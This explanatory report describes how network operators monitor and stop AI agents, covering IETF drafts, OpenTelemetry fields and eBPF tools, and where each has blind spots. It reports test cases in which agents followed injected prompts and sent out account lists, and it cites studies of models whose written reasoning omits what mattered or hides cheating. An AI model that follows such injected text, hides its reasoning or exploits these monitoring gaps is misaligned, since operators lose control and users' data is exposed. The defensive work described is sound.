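# How network operators can observe and stop AI agents in real time

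## What network operators need to see and stop

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and other systems. In a tool call, the model writes a function's name and arguments, a surrounding program runs the function, and the result goes back to the model for use in the next step. On a network, the function might read a router's error counters, search a database of old faults, or write a new configuration to forty switches. Network operators, who run carrier, cloud or enterprise networks, now encounter both agents that work for them and agents belonging to others whose traffic crosses their networks or ends there.

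### The operator's own agents and other people's

Network-management agents are those an operator uses to diagnose, configure or repair its own network. *Problem Statement for Standardizing the northbound Task Interface (NTI)* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes their typical work as diagnosing faults across several parts of a network and repairing the affected services. *What agentic NetOps actually means*, from the trade outlet ITWeb, summarises a paper by the security training body SANS, sponsored by the vendor AlgoSec. It lists what one agent can do with a single request for connectivity: map the path, assess the risk, make the change, validate the outcome and write the audit record. The last step is awkward because the record of the change then comes from the same software that made it.

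The operator has nearly every means of controlling these agents. It issues their credentials, chooses which tools they can reach, and owns the devices they act on. Often a controller, a central program that configures switches and routers, sits between the agents and those devices. *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February, describes an agent that relies on the controller for its map of the network, its telemetry (activity records sent automatically to where they are examined), and enforcement. Such a controller can refuse a change regardless of what the agent's model outputs.

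Third-party agents, such as a customer's shopping assistant or a supplier's ordering agent, run on somebody else's machines, with somebody else's model and prompts. The operator sees packets, addresses, timing and volume, but it sees the content of requests only when the agent uses one of the operator's own services. The operator can block or slow the traffic, require a login or withdraw a credential it issued, but it cannot pause the agent or make it undo what it did elsewhere.

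A network operator may not know that an agent is present. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* describes two proposals for identifying agents, both built on the Domain Name System, the Internet's directory of names. One lets owners publish descriptions of their agents in ordinary DNS records, and the other uses cryptographic certificates to tie an agent's identity to a domain name. Both depend on owners registering their agents. Following an agent's work from one organisation into the next is harder still. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record Brian Trammell saying at a July 2026 meeting that programmers already attach a tracking identifier to each call between their services, and that this works in closed environments but not in open ones.

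A cloud provider can switch off the machines it rents to a customer's agents, but it usually cannot see the prompts. An enterprise may not see them either, even when its staff run third-party agents on company laptops. ITWeb, citing the SANS paper, reports that 60% of organisations could not see the specific prompts that employees sent to generative AI tools.

### The claim that oversight has fallen behind

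Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* that AI agents act too fast for network operators to oversee. They submitted the draft in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the Internet's technical standards. Existing network management, they write, assumes that software follows rules and behaves predictably. But an agent may take a different route to the same goal each time, so nobody can specify in advance every pattern that should raise an alarm. People then have to judge the activity themselves, and there is too much of it, happening too fast, for them to keep up. Operators lack the telemetry and control infrastructure to observe, evaluate and intercept agents at the speed they act, which the draft says makes real-time oversight "functionally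 impossible".

Wu and colleagues add two kinds of failure that even a faster reviewer would miss when checking one action at a time. Several agents can each follow a correct local plan while their combined actions bring the network down. An agent's reasoning and output can also drift as its surroundings change, without any single event that looks like a fault.

The draft gives no data on action rates or review times and reports no incidents. It also lists tools that already interrupt agents, including a pause-and-resume function in the LangGraph framework and a kill switch in a Microsoft toolkit. Its objection is that each tool works inside its own framework and that no outside authority can reach them through a common interface. That claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that agents can't be stopped.

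*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, describes today's networks as partially or conditionally autonomous, with automated tasks in isolated domains and people involved at least for approvals. When a person must approve each change, an agent cannot make changes faster than the person approves them. But NGMN names "Level 4" autonomy, on a scale from the industry association TM Forum, as the industry's next major target. At that level, networks run across domains with minimal human intervention. For network management, then, the mismatch in speed between agents and people is partly a forecast about what happens when operators remove the approvals.

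Wu and colleagues distinguish *control* from *intervention*. Control means setting the boundaries on an agent's devices, operations and baselines before it runs. Intervention is emergency action taken after an agent has crossed a boundary or something has started to go wrong.

### Observations up, commands down

A companion text, *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), proposes a design to address this complaint. The design, called ICON, places three layers on top of the network.

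Human oversight is at the top. People set policies, answer questions that agents pass up to them, issue emergency commands, and criticise an agent's work afterwards so that engineers can adjust its prompts or rules. Below them is the agent management plane ("plane" is networking jargon for a layer of functions with one job). It gathers records from the agents, turns the operator's policies into rules that software can apply, and generates commands such as pause or terminate. It is the decision point, the component that decides whether an action is allowed. The agents run, call their tools and interact with the network in the agent execution plane. This plane also has to contain the enforcement points, the components that allow or block an action. Ma and colleagues want these before an agent starts a task, before each action, and before the final answer goes back to the operator.

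Records travel up this stack, and rules and commands travel down. For example, an agent about to change a router's configuration is already under a rule that limits it to certain devices and hours. If it reaches a step where two policies conflict, or where its confidence score falls below a threshold, the execution plane suspends the task and sends the question up to a person, who approves, rejects or edits the pending steps. If the agent is instead stuck in an endless loop, the person can send an override without waiting for a request. Operators may phrase such commands in plain language, which the management plane translates into structured signals.

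The design has not settled where enforcement belongs. In the first version, dated 6 July, Ma and colleagues drew a separate enforcement component between supervisors and agents. An operator could install it at a gateway (a server through which an agent's calls to models, tools or other agents must pass) or wrap it around each agent. The 19 July version removes this component from the diagram and moves enforcement into the plane where the agents run, though the text still mentions the "ICON client" that the diagram no longer shows. The choice matters because enforcement that shares a runtime with the agent may fail along with it. To cover that case, Ma and colleagues require emergency stops to work out of band, over a path that does not depend on the agent's reasoning or responsiveness.

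The management plane may also be another agent, an "upper-layer supervisor". This would address the complaint that humans react too slowly, but somebody would also have to check the supervising model's judgement.

All of this requires an execution plane where the operator can install things. The operator has no such plane for third-party agents, and the ICON drafts cover only network-management agents.

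### Where the standards work stands

Both ICON drafts are individual submissions to the IETF, not standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after at most six months unless someone renews it and gains formal standing only when a working group adopts it. No IETF area director was responsible for Wu and colleagues' draft when they posted it. The drafts come from employees of two equipment vendors, Huawei and Cisco, and two operators, Telefónica and (for the problem statement only) China Mobile. Both are intended for "informational" status, so even publication would not make them standards.

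By 25 August 2026, no working group had adopted either draft. Wu and colleagues had not revised the problem statement since posting it on 5 July, and Ma and colleagues had revised their draft once. Both file names mark the drafts as intended for the IETF's Operations and Management Area Working Group. None of the seventeen items on the agenda for that group's 20 July session was an ICON draft (IETF, 2026), although Qin Wu was listed to present something else and Benoît Claise, one of the group's two chairs, had reviewed the problem statement.

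Related efforts have attracted more interest. At the meeting where Trammell spoke, which was about protocols for communication between agents, participants favoured a new working group by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but rejected its initial scope by 124 to 38. The proposed charter left out the behavioural security of agents. According to the IETF minutes, one participant objected and asked for audit signals that would help applications detect misuse. A working group with that charter would standardise how agents communicate but leave their supervision to others.

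Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than one might expect. There is some duplication within the IETF's operations area. Pei (2026), in *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution*, proposes to the same working group a format for recording agent failures and tracing them to their causes, and wants it on the standards track.

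TM Forum, whose scale of autonomy NGMN uses, is drafting IG1507, "Intervention and Control for Agentic Operation". Wu and colleagues list the version 1.0.0 draft on TM Forum's wiki among their background references. Its title shares their central term, but they attribute no particular requirement to it. For now, the draft only indicates that TM Forum is working on controls for agents as well as levels of autonomy. Operators cannot yet write it into a contract as a finished specification.

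### Loop delay and exposure

Ma and colleagues require that a supervisor be able to stop a running agent "immediately", but they don't specify a time limit. The useful measure is the loop delay, which is the time from an agent's action until an intervention takes effect. This delay has four parts.

*loop delay = time to observe + time to transport + time to decide + time to act*

To stop an agent, a sensor has to register its action, the record has to reach the decision point, a person or program has to judge it, and the command has to travel back and take effect. Intervention prevents a harm only if these steps together take less time than the harm takes to occur after the action. If an agent starts copying a customer database over a link that needs twenty minutes to transfer it, a 30-second response stops the agent after one-fortieth of the data has been copied. But if the agent writes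 a faulty filter to a border router, traffic drops as soon as the router applies it, so the same response can only shorten the outage.

While the loop runs, the agents carry on. Exposure is the number of actions that they can complete in that time.

*exposure = number of agents × actions per second per agent × loop delay*

If an operator takes 30 seconds to see and stop a fleet of 200 agents, each taking 2 actions a second, the fleet will take 200 × 2 × 30 = 12,000 actions in that time. To limit the fleet to 100 actions, the operator would need to see and stop it within a quarter of a second, which is about how long a person takes to react to a light and far too short to read a log entry.

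It helps to know which part of the delay is largest. Suppose the 30 seconds consist of 1 to observe, 1 to transport, 25 for a person to decide and 3 to act. Telemetry with no delay would still leave 28 seconds and 11,200 actions. A program that decides in a tenth of a second would cut the total delay to 5.1 seconds and the exposure to 2,040 actions. Better sensors alone therefore do little while a person makes the decision. When the problem is a combination of actions, the time to observe also includes the wait until enough of them have happened to show the pattern.

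Exposure counts actions but doesn't measure damage. Most of the 12,000 actions may be harmless reads; if one in a thousand does harm, 12 are harmful. A single agent that makes one change a minute has an exposure of half an action in the same 30 seconds, but that one change may cut off a city. The formula also assumes that agents act at a steady pace and that the stop command halts them all at once.

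### Waiting for the check

An operator can avoid this problem with an in-line check, which an action must pass before it takes effect. Actions that the check recognises as harmful never happen, but every action takes longer. If a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each action in the example, an action that took half a second now takes 30.5 seconds. The fleet slows by a factor of 61 and occupies nearly 200 reviewers full time. An automatic check of 50 milliseconds reduces the pace by about 9%, but it catches only what its rules or model can recognise in that time.

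An asynchronous check runs while the action proceeds. It doesn't slow the action and can take longer to reach a judgement, but it can only limit later harm, and loop delay and exposure apply to it in full. Human approval therefore suits changes that are rare and hard to reverse, and Ma and colleagues ask that operators be able to mark certain operations as needing it.

Either sort of check needs a point where the operator can intervene, and many sources of records don't provide one. A copy of network traffic sent to a monitoring system can show much of what an agent does, but the operator cannot use it to block any of that activity. According to ITWeb, the SANS paper calls visibility without a path to enforcement mere observation. A gateway can both observe and intercept calls, but only those that pass through it. With third-party agents, operators often can block an address instantly but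 know almost nothing about what the agent behind it was doing or how many legitimate users share that address.

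## Records that agents produce about themselves

The simplest place to record an agent's task is in the software that runs the agent, because that software handles every prompt, model output, tool call and result. Developers do this with instrumentation, code that writes a record when a step starts or ends. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes formats and code libraries for such records. Wu and colleagues describe it as the industry standard and list what it leaves out.

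### One repair, step by step

A trace is the linked record of one task, and a span is the timed record of one step in it. Suppose an alarm goes off because a backbone link is losing packets. The operator's fault agent reads the link's error counters, diagnoses a failing optical module, has a second agent move the traffic to another link, and then checks that packets are getting through. The trace might contain nine spans, labelled with OpenTelemetry's names for the steps.

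| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent fault-agent` | 0–36 | The whole task |
| 2 | 1 | `chat model-a` | 0–4 | Model outputs a call for the error counters |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool read_counters` | 4–5 | Tool returns the counters |
| 4 | 1 | `chat model-a` | 5–11 | Model outputs a diagnosis and a plan |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent config-agent` | 11–31 | Fault agent delegates the change |
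| 6 | 5 | `chat model-b` | 12–18 | Second agent's model writes the configuration |
| 7 | 5 | `execute_tool apply_config` | 18–30 | Controller applies the configuration |
| 8 | 1 | `execute_tool read_counters` | 31–32 | Fault agent verifies the result |
| 9 | 1 | `chat model-a` | 32–36 | Model writes the closing report |

Span 1 is the root span, the only one without a parent. An engineer who finds an unexpected setting on a router can start at span 7, go up to span 5 and then to the root, and find the alarm that started the process. The four model calls took 20 of the 36 seconds, and applying the configuration took another 12.

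The table is tidier than what an operator would see during the task, because OpenTelemetry's libraries normally send a span only after it has ended. Span 7 reaches the operator at second 30 at the earliest, 12 seconds after the change began, and the root span arrives last. The time to observe a step therefore includes the length of the step, so an operator who wants to interrupt a long configuration change needs a record sent when the change starts.

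### Carrying the trace between systems

The two agents may run on different machines and use software from different vendors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends marking a span like number 5 as "client" when the second agent runs in a separate process, and allows "internal" when both share one. When the processes are separate, the request has to carry the trace identifier.

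Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), specifies how. The calling system adds a header named `traceparent` to its web request, with four parts:

- the version of the format;
- a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, which stays the same for the whole task;
- a parent identifier of 16 hexadecimal digits, which names the span that made the call;
- a set of flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the trace.

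In the example, the fault agent sends the trace identifier and the identifier of span 5. The configuration agent keeps the trace identifier and records span 5 as the parent of its own spans. When it calls the controller, it puts the identifier of span 7 in the parent field. An optional second header, `tracestate`, holds extra data for specific vendors' tools.

These headers don't record what happened. Each system sends its spans to the operator separately, and software there joins the spans whose identifiers match. If any system drops the header, the next one starts a new trace. The change to the router would then be in a separate trace, with nothing connecting it to the alarm.

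Tool calls also need to be traced. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a client in the agent's software sends requests to a server that offers the tools. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions cover how W3C identifiers are passed, spans for both client and server, and how long the operation takes at each end.

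An operator that runs its own MCP server can get two records of every call, one from the agent's client software and one from the server. If the client's span lasts 1.0 second and the server's lasts 0.7, transport and waiting took the other 0.3 seconds. If the client has a span for a call to `apply_config` and the server has no matching span, either the call never arrived, the server failed to record it, or the client's record is false. The operator could not detect any of these possibilities from the agent's record alone.

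### OpenTelemetry's fields and their status

OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the fields in a span, which let an operator write one query for agents from several vendors. The main fields for agents and model calls come from the agent conventions and from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Field | What it holds | When to record it |
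|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Type of step, such as `chat` or `invoke_agent` | Always |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Company or service that supplies the model | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` | Which agent ran | Where they apply or are available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Session to which the step belongs | When available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model that the software requested | When available |
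| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Amount of text in and out, in tokens (word fragments) | Recommended |
| `error.type` | Kind of failure, such as `timeout` | When the step failed |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text that went to the model and came back | Only if someone opts in |

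The last row matters most for oversight because a model's output messages include its tool calls and their arguments. With the default settings, span 6 in the example would show that a model ran for six seconds and how many tokens it produced, but not the configuration it wrote. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is likely to contain personal or other sensitive data. An operator running agents on its own routers has good reason to record it, at least for agents that can change something, and then has to decide who may read it.

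The field that names a model's provider can be misleading even though it is required. Many providers offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so instrumentation may enter "openai" for a model that another company hosts. OpenTelemetry allows this and lists the model names and the server address as further clues to the actual provider.

For tool calls over MCP, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists `mcp.method.name` for the request type, `mcp.protocol.version` for the protocol version, and `mcp.resource.uri` for the address of whatever the agent read, such as a file or database table.

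All of these names may still change. OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development". According to Wang, the project moved the generative AI and MCP conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August. Its front page has "TODO" in place of the schema address, which identifies the set of names a record follows.

The field names have changed often. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens and required tool names in the names of tool spans. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose instrumentation follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and offer the new ones through a setting. Two agents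 bought a year apart may therefore record the same fact under different names. An alarm rule that searches for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss the older agent without raising an error. Wang advises operators to pin the version they use and test what their agents emit, which is sensible for anyone who wants to trigger a shutdown from these fields.

Wu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that OpenTelemetry is a passive channel for performance data and doesn't evaluate an agent's decisions. That is true, though it was never meant to evaluate them. Its conventions do include an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, that lets an outside evaluator attach a score and an explanation to the step it has judged.

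### Two drafts for fuller records

Two Internet-Drafts from July 2026 propose more requirements than OpenTelemetry has. Pei's proposal for recording agent failures, which is before the IETF's operations working group, is built on events rather than OpenTelemetry's spans. Every event must have nine fields: format version, event identifier, session identifier, timestamp, sequence number, actor, task phase, event type and status. Pei recommends trace and span identifiers but does not require them, and wants developers to reuse the W3C ones where a trace exists.

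The draft defines 21 event types. They cover the start and end of a session, new and revised plans, delegation, model and tool calls, memory access, checkpoints, verification, recovery attempts and human intervention. An actor can be an agent, a model, a person, a tool or the environment.

The most useful feature for real-time oversight is that `tool.call` and `tool.result` are separate events, and an event can have the status "started". In the example, the operator could receive a record of the configuration change when it begins, at second 18, which is 12 seconds earlier than with a span sent when the change ends. That leaves time to stop a change that the controller applies one router at a time.

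In Pei, a delegation record names both agents and must include a reference to the instruction that one gave the other. If the fault agent told the configuration agent to move traffic to the wrong link, the trace above would show only that the configuration agent made the change. Operators need a record of the instruction to apply Pei's rule that, when an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, the main suspect is the agent that gave it.

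The second draft, *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from CAICT, a Chinese state research institute for telecommunications. It also uses a tree of spans but makes more of its contents compulsory. Agent-side instrumentation must give every step an identifier and a parent, and record the step's inputs, state and outputs, with times in milliseconds. For each tool call, it must also record the parameters, result, status and number of retries. It must be able to mask sensitive data in tool-call parameters, but the draft only recommends this ability for inputs and outputs in general.

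Wang and colleagues make it optional for instrumentation to store records locally and send them once a broken connection recovers. A shopping assistant can do without this, but it should be more than optional on a network, because a network-management agent can cut off the path over which its own records travel. The operator will most want the records from just before the cut.

The CAICT draft also differs from Pei's in that it would put inputs and outputs in the record itself. Pei prefers to record a hash (a short fingerprint of the content), a sensitivity label and the address of a protected store where authorised people can read the original. An investigator can later use the hash to check that nobody has altered the original. Pei's approach is safer for privacy but slows automatic checks, which must fetch the original before judging it.

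References in Pei's scheme can also have one of three provenance labels: "observed", "self-reported" or "derived". Pei doesn't formally define these labels, but the rules around them make their meanings fairly clear. A controller's record that it changed a router is observed. An agent's explanation of why it requested the change is self-reported. A summary that another program compiled from the trace is derived. When the labels conflict, Pei wants investigators to prefer direct evidence from tools, verifiers and state changes over claims in prose.

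But the label is optional in the data format, and whoever produces the record fills it in. Faulty agent software could mark its own claim as "observed". Pei partly addresses this by requiring proof of a record's origin and by telling diagnosis systems to treat anything an agent generated as untrusted. Operators would do better to assign the label themselves when they receive a record, based on which system sent it.

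Pei claims no interoperable implementation of the format so far, and says only that it grew out of fields in use in ongoing experiments.

### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they produce an answer or a tool call. The ICON drafts and Pei disagree about whether operators should insist on having it. Ma and colleagues set four observability requirements for network-management agents:

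- OBS-1: the operator can see the complete trajectory (the ordered sequence of decisions, actions and observations), including the chain of thought. For a network change, the record must connect the reasoning to the configuration lines that changed and to the network's state afterwards.
- OBS-2: the operator can see how the agent interpreted its task, which alarms or measurements it relied on, and its confidence scores.
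- OBS-3: the system collects measures of the agent's health, such as delays, failed configuration operations, rollbacks, token use and completed tasks.
- OBS-4: an audit log that nobody can alter lets investigators attribute an outcome to the interpretation of the task, the model's inference or a tool call.

The CAICT draft similarly recommends keeping a record of each model inference, labelled "plan", "think", "observe" or "decide", with the input context and the resulting decision.

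Pei forbids implementations from requiring hidden chain of thought. They may record a summary or explanation that the model generates, but they must label it self-reported and must not treat it as an authoritative description of the model's computation.

The disagreement is partly about what data an operator can obtain. Some commercial providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and no telemetry format can recover text that the provider withholds. An operator using a model from one of these providers could not satisfy OBS-1 as written. Wang likewise points out that OpenTelemetry's agent spans can show the structure of a task but not a model's private reasoning. The reasoning-token count in version 1.41 measures the amount of reasoning, not its content.

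Knowing whether to believe an agent's written reasoning is harder than getting access to it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) found that when models used a hint to reach an answer, the rate at which their written reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%. But *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could expose cheating on programming tasks far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. Neither paper tested network-management agents, and the models are now more than a year old, so the rates don't transfer to an agent that an operator might install today.

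The two findings are compatible. A sign of trouble in an agent's reasoning is worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that all is well, because the text may leave out whatever mattered. So an operator can reasonably pause a configuration change because of a suspicious passage, but should not approve one on the strength of a reassuring passage. This is close to Pei's position on how to treat the text, and it still gives Ma and colleagues a reason to collect it.

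The timing in the example also supports Ma and colleagues, because the model outputs its plan to move the traffic by second 11 and the change starts at second 18. The configuration from span 6 also exists by second 18, and a program can compare it with the operator's rules without reading the reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they argue that operators can't validate an agent's planned changes before those changes reach the infrastructure unless they can inspect this reasoning. The reasoning helps where the configuration is valid but pointless or aimed at the wrong fault.

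Operators can also check much of the information specified in OBS-1 and OBS-2 against other records. If the agent's reasoning cites errors on both ends of the link but span 3 shows that the agent read the counters at only one end, the explanation is wrong, whatever happened inside the model. Comparing the explanation with the tool calls is therefore more useful than reading the explanation alone.

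Confidence scores deserve more suspicion than Ma and colleagues give them. They want a low score to send a task to a person, but don't specify how to calculate the score. If the model just writes "90% confident", that is another self-report, though the operator can test it against results. Suppose an agent gave that figure for 200 diagnoses and 130 were right. Its real success rate at "90%" is 130 ÷ 200 = 65%. A rule that sends anything below 80% to a person would have sent none of the 200 cases, including the 70 that were wrong. A corrected score, which Pei would presumably label "derived", is much more useful, but the operator needs a history of outcomes to calculate it and has to build a new one when the model changes.

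### Steps that leave no record

Instrumentation is voluntary, and Wang notes that agent spans appear only if the agent's framework or some added code emits them. A gap in a trace may therefore mean that nothing happened or that something happened in code nobody had instrumented. A tool that runs a script on a server may appear as a single `execute_tool` span even if the script opened forty connections. Checking such a span requires records from outside the agent, such as those from the operating system's kernel.

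The operator can require its own network-management agents to be instrumented, but it cannot require this of third-party agents. Third-party owners who do instrument their agents will usually send the records to their own systems. If a third-party agent attaches a `traceparent` header to its requests, the operator can group the requests that share a trace identifier. But anyone can put any 32 digits in that header, so Pei rules out trace identifiers from another organisation as proof of trust or identity.

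Even a cooperative owner would withhold much of what its agent records. Pei recommends that raw prompts, outputs and reasoning summaries stay within the organisation that produced them unless a declared diagnostic purpose requires otherwise. This protects the owner's customers, but the network operator will mostly receive identifiers and timings, most of which it could get from the traffic anyway.

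The records of well-instrumented agents also have a gap around human approval. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenTelemetry has no way to mark a step in a trace as high-risk, suspended by the system and waiting for a person's approval. They attribute this to OpenTelemetry's origins in cloud services, which call one another and finish without waiting for a person.

Suppose the change in span 7 needs approval and the engineer on duty takes ten minutes to answer. The span stays open and the operator's monitoring receives nothing, so a task waiting for approval looks just like one that has hung. A supervisor program that stops silent tasks after five minutes would kill a healthy repair halfway through, while one that never stops them would leave a stuck agent running.

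Developers can add their own field, such as "awaiting approval", but other vendors' tools won't recognise it, and if it is sent with the span, it arrives after the wait is over. Pei's format only partly solves this. It has an event for a completed human decision, but its five statuses ("started", "ok", "error", "cancelled" and "unknown") don't include "suspended". Pei requires collectors to keep event types they don't recognise, so a vendor could send an "approval requested" event today and expect it to reach the supervisor program. But until vendors agree on the event's name and meaning, that program would not recognise it as a signal to wait.

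## Observation from the kernel and the network card

An operator that hosts an agent on its own servers can record much of what the agent does without help from the agent's software. Every program, instrumented or not, relies on the operating system to open files, start other programs and send data. If the operator records those requests, the script that appeared as a single `execute_tool` span in the agent's trace shows up as a process with forty connections, each with a time and an address.

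### System calls and eBPF

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. Other programs must ask the kernel for access to the disk or the network, and these requests are called system calls. On Linux, `execve` runs a program, `openat2` opens a file and `connect` opens a network connection. An agent that runs a script to change a router has to make calls like these, whichever framework its developers used.

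eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets an operator run small programs inside the kernel without modifying it. Engineers originally designed it for filtering packets. Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, a verifier checks that the program will finish and that it uses memory safely. The operator attaches the program to a hook, such as the start of a system call, and it runs every time the server reaches that point. Hooks can also go on functions in ordinary programs and libraries. The eBPF program puts its findings in a buffer, and a normal program outside the kernel reads them from there.

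### AgentSight: matching model traffic to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record an agent's exchanges with its model and the system calls that follow, then matches the two. Agents usually reach their models over TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, so captured packets are unreadable. But the agent's software must pass plain text to an encryption library, such as OpenSSL, before sending it. AgentSight hooks the library's `SSL_write` function, which receives outgoing text, and its `SSL_read` function, which returns incoming text after decryption. Models often stream their answers in fragments, so a program outside the kernel reassembles them.

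Other hooks record new processes and system calls. A busy server makes too many system calls to store, so a filter in the kernel tracks the agent's process tree (the agent's process and all its descendants) and discards events from other processes.

Suppose a model's response contains an instruction for the configuration agent to run `python move_traffic.py`, and 80 milliseconds later the kernel records an `execve` call for Python. AgentSight links the call to the response by checking whether the new process descends from the agent, whether the call came soon enough after the response (the window is 100 to 500 milliseconds long), and whether the call's arguments match the response's text, as the file name does here. When the script then connects to the switches, the process tree links those connections to the same response.

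AgentSight sends the matched trace to another AI model, with a prompt to act as a security analyst. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score. The analysis is slow and costs money, so it runs asynchronously.

Zheng and colleagues describe three test cases. In one, a coding agent had to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the server's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside machine. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the observing model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's task. The trace already included the transmission, so the model flagged the attack only after the list had been sent.

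Another agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. AgentSight flagged the unusual consumption, and the observing model identified the loop. An asynchronous check suits this kind of fault much better, because an extra minute of repeated searches does little harm.

In the last case, six coding agents worked on one code repository and produced 3,153 events even after merging. Some agents delayed each other by locking files that the others needed. An agent's own record might have shown only a slow step, so this is some evidence that kernel records can help with the failures between agents that worry Wu and colleagues.

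AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average, over three runs of each. The abstract's figure of "less than 3%" is this average, and writing code took 4.9% longer. Zheng and colleagues don't report how long the observing model took to reach a verdict or how often it would raise a false alarm. An operator would need both numbers before using AgentSight's verdicts to stop an agent.

### AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the agent

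The process tree and the half-second window both fail when an agent's action takes effect later. For example, an agent might write a script and set the server's scheduler to run it every hour. Network-management agents have good reasons to do this, such as checking a repaired link overnight. The scheduler starts the script, so the script's process doesn't descend from the agent's, and the agent may have finished long before the script runs.

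Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by labelling the files and connections themselves. Like AgentSight, their tool reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the thread (a single line of execution within a process) that sent the prompt a number, the `chain_id`. The kernel-side program then passes this label on under fixed rules:

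- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label. Any process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
- When a labelled process sends data over a network connection, the connection stores the label, and a receiving process can pick it up.

In the scheduler example, the script's file keeps the label after the agent exits. The scheduler opens the file an hour later and acquires the label, so every connection the script makes carries the number of the model exchange that produced the script.

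Labels that spread on contact could soon cover the whole server. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new chain for each independent prompt and linking it to the old chain if one influenced the other. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones and rejects labels from other sessions, but still records the transfers it blocks. Operators can make labels expire after a set time.

The kernel limits an eBPF program's stack (its immediate working memory) to 512 bytes, enough for about 80 English words, while an agent's prompt may run to many thousands. AgentLoupe therefore uses separate scratch memory and searches in the kernel only for keywords that mark OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. These keywords usually appear near the start of a message. A program outside the kernel decompresses and reassembles the messages.

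AgentLoupe also caps each captured TLS record near 128 KiB, or roughly 130,000 characters, and flags any it cuts short. Captured text waits in a 64 MiB buffer, which holds about 512 records of the maximum size. If 200 agents on one server each produced such a record every second and the program reading the buffer stalled, the buffer would fill in about 2.6 seconds. Most records will be much smaller, but the reading program is most likely to stall when the server is already having problems.

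Bao and colleagues tested two cases. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that later opened a remote-control connection. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries across five model exchanges and traced the connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In the second, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. An AI model that analysed the traces reported the attacks with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

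Those scores are a model's ratings of two attacks that the researchers set up, not accuracy rates. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They still call the association between actions and model exchanges "definitive", which is too strong, because a label can establish that a process opened a file an agent had written, but not that the file's contents caused what the process did next.

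Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight again on their own machine. Both teams timed the same three kinds of task, but they used different code and different versions of the agent, Claude Code. The table gives the extra time each task took.

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
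| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's slowdown seems to come from passing labels. With that function off, the slowdown was at most 3.1%, and compiling was 0.1% faster than with no monitoring. Monitoring can't speed up a compiler, so differences that small are noise. An 8% slowdown would add about three seconds to the 36-second link repair described earlier, which most operators could accept. Neither team tested an agent that manages a network.

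### The semantic gap

Zheng and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between an agent's purpose, as expressed in its prompts and responses, and its effects on the system, as shown by system calls. Neither source alone is enough to tell whether anyone intended an action.

A kernel record may show that a process added a job to the scheduler. As Bao and colleagues point out, whether that is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. Falco and Tracee, two established tools for monitoring system calls, would record the change either way, but not the request. An application trace has the opposite weakness, since it can omit everything a script did.

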